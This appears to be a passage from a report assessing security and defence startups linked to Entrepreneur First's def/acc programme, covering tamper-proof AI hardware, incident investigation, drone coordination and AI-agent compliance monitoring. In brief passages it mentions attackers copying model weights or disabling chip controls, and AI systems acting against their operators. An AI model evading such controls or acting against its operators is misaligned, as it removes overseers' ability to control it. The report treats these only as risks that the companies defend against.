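Jonathan Happel founded TamperSec to stop physical tampering with the computers that run AI. Catalyze Impact, which runs a London programme for people starting AI safety organisations, has published a profile of the company. An attacker with physical access to a chip may be able to alter it at the scale of nanometres, and could then read confidential data, copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) or switch off controls built into the chip.

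TamperSec is developing a secure box that fits onto existing servers. The system relies on a secret "attestation" key, which a computer uses to prove to outsiders that it is still in its original state. If the box detects tampering, it deletes the key, and the computer can no longer provide that proof.

Some of the ideas behind def/acc depend on a device like this. Buterin's weekly approvals for AI hardware would be useless if the owner could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism. Governments checking one another's data centres under a treaty would have the same problem. In the meantime, AI companies have a commercial reason to buy the device, because it would make their models harder to steal.

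TamperSec said its full-time work began in September 2024, the month def/acc was due to start. It credited def/acc as one of four supporters, along with Impact Academy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Catalyze, but didn't say how much each had contributed or whether EF had invested. Catalyze ran its programme that winter, when EF's funded teams would have been preparing for their seed rounds. Happel may therefore have moved to Catalyze after EF's first twelve weeks without receiving EF's money, though he could have done both.

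By early 2025 TamperSec had built two versions of its hardware and planned to have outsiders try to break it. It was recruiting two kinds of engineer and a business development lead. It wanted up to $1.5 million to expand and another $500,000 for a way to share security test results without revealing how to defeat the product. The company hoped to have a product on the market in 2025. There is no public record of a launch, a customer or an independent test since then.

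### The demo days

EF's demo days give a rough idea of how many defensive companies it was producing. Def/acc teams were due to finish in mid-February 2025, so the April demo day is the most likely place to find them. EF listed 24 companies for that event, three of which worked on security or defence: HelmGuard, Mutable Tactics and Parakeet. The list does not mention def/acc, and it may be incomplete, since it is alphabetical and stops at R.

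None of the 24 companies pitched a defence against pandemics. ChronosDx came closest, with a chip that detects tiny traces of disease in under 20 minutes, but it was testing the chip with laboratories and diagnostic companies. One would expect this gap if Nielsen is right that markets pay too little for protection that benefits everybody, but it could equally mean that few biologists applied.

Entrepreneur First listed 11 companies for the January 2025 demo day, none of them clearly in security or defence. This is little evidence against def/acc, because its teams still had weeks left to prepare.

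Asymmetric is missing from the April list, which includes the companies that would come just before and after it alphabetically. This is weak evidence that it did not come from the cohort. But Asymmetric did not announce itself publicly until January 2026, and it may have preferred to meet investors privately.

### Asymmetric Security

Asymmetric investigates cyberattacks after they happen. Its chief executive, Alexis Carlier, worked on AI security at RAND and was an early member of GovAI, an AI policy think tank. His co-founder Zainab Ali Majid spent more than five years at the security firm Stroz Friedberg, leading investigations for large companies. Entrepreneur First's *2026-Q2 Portfolio News* (2026) names a third co-founder, Pippa Thompson.

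Asymmetric Security began with business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a work email account, usually to trick someone into sending money. According to Arghire's *Asymmetric Security Emerges From Stealth With $4.2 Million in Funding*, the company's software gathers evidence from email, login and cloud systems, works out what the attacker did and recommends a response. Human investigators decide the difficult cases. Entrepreneur First advertises these investigations at half the price other firms charge.

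Asymmetric still needs people for its investigations. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI-Pilled Cyber Defense*, an interview with Carlier from early 2026, the host Nathan Labenz said that off-the-shelf AI models could already reach 90% accuracy on many investigative tasks. But a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each step right would complete a ten-step investigation without error only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Asymmetric therefore sells finished investigations instead of software, and uses the data from its cases to improve its tools. Insurance companies help it find customers.

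Carlier estimated that amateurs and ordinary criminals carry out roughly 80% of attacks. Asymmetric eventually wants to investigate the more dangerous remainder too, including ransomware, dishonest insiders and attacks by governments. Carlier conceded that the company would be worth far less if AI does not become as capable as he expects.

He also responds to the worry about dual use. He argues that people who specialise in investigating attacks don't tend to become outstanding hackers, so teaching AI to investigate may help defenders more than attackers. This is a better argument than a company selling a tool that finds flaws can make, but it relies on how people's skills develop, and an AI model may transfer skills between tasks more easily than people do. A model that has learned to find the traces of a break-in could also help an intruder erase them.

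Asymmetric Security's work extends beyond helping victims of fraud. In *Founding Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement from March, the company described building realistic training scenarios and evaluations to improve the defensive skills of leading AI developers' models. It did not name the developers. If they use these tools, the effect could be much larger than that of Asymmetric's email investigations. Carlier and Majid also mentor researchers in security and dangerous-capability testing at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research.

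Susa Ventures led Asymmetric's $4.2 million pre-seed round in January 2026, with Halcyon Ventures, Overlook Ventures and individual investors. Arghire does not list EF among the investors, although EF includes Asymmetric in its portfolio.

### Mutable Tactics

Colin MacLeod, a former British Army officer who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, and robotics specialist Enrique Muñoz de Cote founded Mutable Tactics in August 2024, shortly before def/acc's latest joining date. They could have been one of the few existing teams Clifford was willing to take, or they could have met through an ordinary EF cohort that ended in July.

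Military drones often need one operator each, and many stop being useful when they lose contact. Mutable Tactics is writing software that lets one person direct several drones. The operator sets the goal and the limits, and the software turns them into instructions that each drone can follow on its own, even without GPS or a radio link. While the operator flies one drone by hand, the software moves the others into position.

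Seraphim Space, which led Mutable Tactics' $2.1 million pre-seed round in March 2026, stressed that officers can step in whenever they need to, according to *Mutable Tactics closes pre-seed funding round* (Leah Martin, 2026). But officers can hardly step in while the link is down, which is when the software is supposed to be most useful. Human control then consists of the limits the operator set beforehand, and it depends heavily on how well the drones keep to them.

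EF and the British government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund joined the round. The money will pay for engineers in Cambridge and for tests with two European governments. In its April 2025 pitch, the company reported beating 75 teams, some from large defence contractors, in a Danish-Ukrainian counter-drone competition.

Stopping drones is defensive, but software that coordinates drones could probably support an attack too. If Mutable Tactics did come from def/acc, Leong was right to predict that some of the companies would work on autonomous weapons or something close to them, and it would be the sort of company Buterin is wary of.

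### HelmGuard and Parakeet Security

When HelmGuard pitched to investors in April 2025, it offered "the first cybersecurity superintelligence platform", which was to provide continuous security intelligence about a customer's staff and AI systems. By September 2026 its main product was software for governance, risk and compliance, the work of showing that a company follows its rules and manages its risks. Compliance teams usually send suppliers questionnaires and check documents by hand. HelmGuard's AI agents instead collect the information directly from the companies' systems, according to Tech.eu's *HelmGuard raises $7.3M to move compliance beyond paperwork* (2026).

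This may be an example of customers drawing a company away from its original aim, since banks have to pay for compliance whether or not it makes anyone safer. But checking a supplier's systems ought to find more weaknesses than reading its answers to a questionnaire. HelmGuard also monitors the behaviour of other AI agents and plans to expand that work, according to Coverager's *HelmGuard raises $7.3 million*. This is closer to Clifford's question about a world full of agents than anything in the original pitch.

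HelmGuard's founders are John Daley, who spent eight years as an executive at the data company Palantir, and Jack Miller, who has researched AI security. Entrepreneur First (EF) credits Daley with leading Palantir's largest cybersecurity deal, worth $200 million over five years. Infinity Ventures and Frontline led HelmGuard's $7.3 million seed round, and EF took part. SecurityWeek's *HelmGuard Raises $7.3 Million for Agentic GRC and Security* gives 2024 as the founding year, which is consistent with the team having formed during def/acc.

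Parakeet protects AI systems that talk to people, such as automated telephone agents. Its founders are audio researchers, some of whom worked on Amazon's Alexa, and it works with AI developers and large companies, according to CyberSecTools' *Parakeet Security*. In April 2025 it told investors it had six pilots, nine design partnerships (in which a customer helps shape the product) and $250,000 of possible deals. It has not announced a funding round.

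### Money, customers and risk

| Company | Named link to def/acc | Announced round | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TamperSec | Yes | None; grants and programme support | Two versions of the hardware |
| Asymmetric Security | No | $4.2 million | Help with "hundreds of cyber attacks" |
| Mutable Tactics | No | $2.1 million | Planned tests with two governments |
| HelmGuard AI | No | $7.3 million | Seven-figure revenue |
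| Parakeet Security | No | None | Six pilots in 2025 |

Funding is the best documented result. Asymmetric, Mutable Tactics and HelmGuard raised $13.6 million between them. EF contributed to two of the rounds, but outside investors led all three, judging that the companies could become valuable.

The sums are ordinary for young EF companies. Two others from the April 2025 demo day raised comparable amounts in spring 2026. Bubble Robotics, which makes underwater robots, raised $5 million, and Asterix Health, which provides remote doctors, raised £2.1 million. Defensive companies can evidently raise money, but investors still put far more into making AI more capable. In May 2026 EF announced $75 million in funding for Standard Intelligence, which trains AI to operate computers, more than five times what the three defensive companies raised together.

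The evidence that people use the products comes mostly from the companies themselves. Asymmetric's figure of hundreds of attacks is the strongest because it refers to completed work, though it comes from a job advertisement. HelmGuard's revenue figure also comes from a job advertisement, Jack and Jill's *Founding Engineer, Agent Systems at Helmguard*, which does not make clear whether the figure is annual. HelmGuard's and Parakeet's 2025 figures are weaker still, because startups count deals as being in their "pipeline" before customers have agreed to pay, and founders have an incentive to count generously on a demo day.

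Nobody has published evidence that any of the five companies has made a catastrophe less likely. Asymmetric has probably reduced some ordinary harm, since clients that learn how an intruder got in can block that route. TamperSec most directly addresses the dangers that worry people in AI safety, but it has no known customers. A treaty on AI chips would create some, but TamperSec can't bring about a treaty by selling hardware.

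### What EF did next

The closest thing to a second def/acc cohort was a one-day AI security hackathon in London in 2025. Prince and Josh organised it at two weeks' notice near the end of their EF internship, without waiting for EF's permission. BlueDot Impact co-hosted it and provided most of the money. More than 160 people registered for about 30 places.

A dozen teams worked for over 12 hours at the hackathon, and three shared £2,000 in prizes. Every project had to contribute to AI safety and be able to grow into a business that venture investors would fund. Entrepreneur First's *AI Security Hackathon* suggested, among other ideas, detecting fraud that uses AI-generated voices and restricting what AI agents can do on a computer. Clifford gave the opening talk. BlueDot and the sponsors were keen to repeat the event, and the interns planned another for 22 November.

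The registrations suggest that many technical people were curious about starting a safety company. They are weaker evidence of EF's own commitment, since two interns did most of the work and another organisation paid most of the costs.

Clifford is also less available than he was. He advised the prime minister on AI until summer 2025. By late 2026 he was leading international affairs at Anthropic and had become EF's non-executive chair, a role that doesn't normally involve running programmes. It isn't clear whether he still advises the def/acc teams, as he promised to in 2024. His website lists nine companies that EF has funded. None of the five here is among them, but he seems to have picked better-known ones.

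### Other programmes' records

Catalyze Impact was much more open about its winter 2024/25 programme, which overlapped with def/acc. It introduced all eleven organisations, though one was still keeping its name secret. For most of them, it listed the founders, legal structure, plans and how much money they wanted. Readers can therefore look up what became of them, including any that failed.

At least seven of Catalyze's eleven organisations were non-profits or expected to become one. More Light, for example, protects people who report wrongdoing at AI companies, and Luthien develops ways to keep AI systems under control even if they act against their operators. EF's offer of money for shares would have suited few of the eleven. Many were also asking for donations, which gave Catalyze a reason to publicise them that EF lacked. Startups may want to hide their plans from competitors, but EF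 could have published how many teams it funded without naming any.

Seldon Lab, a San Francisco programme for AI security startups, has published less about its companies' results than Catalyze but more than EF. It lists Andon Labs, Lucid Computing, Workshop Labs "and others" in its first group, and reports that they raised more than $10 million and sold to Anthropic and xAI. It does not name Asymmetric, so there is no evidence that the two programmes should share credit for that company.

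When a commenter asked what difference Seldon had made, its co-founder Esben Kran credited it with at least $565,000 of investment that the companies would not otherwise have received. He also credited it with the success of Workshop Labs' funding round, which he said Workshop Labs had reported independently. He said Seldon had helped companies write their safety mission into their legal registration, and had blocked an investor who he thought might have had a 40% chance of destroying one company's mission. Seldon had less influence over the companies' strategy, he said, because the founders had strong opinions. These are Kran's estimates of his own programme's value, and the 40% is plainly a guess. But the companies he named could contradict him, and EF has made no comparable claims about def/acc that others could check.
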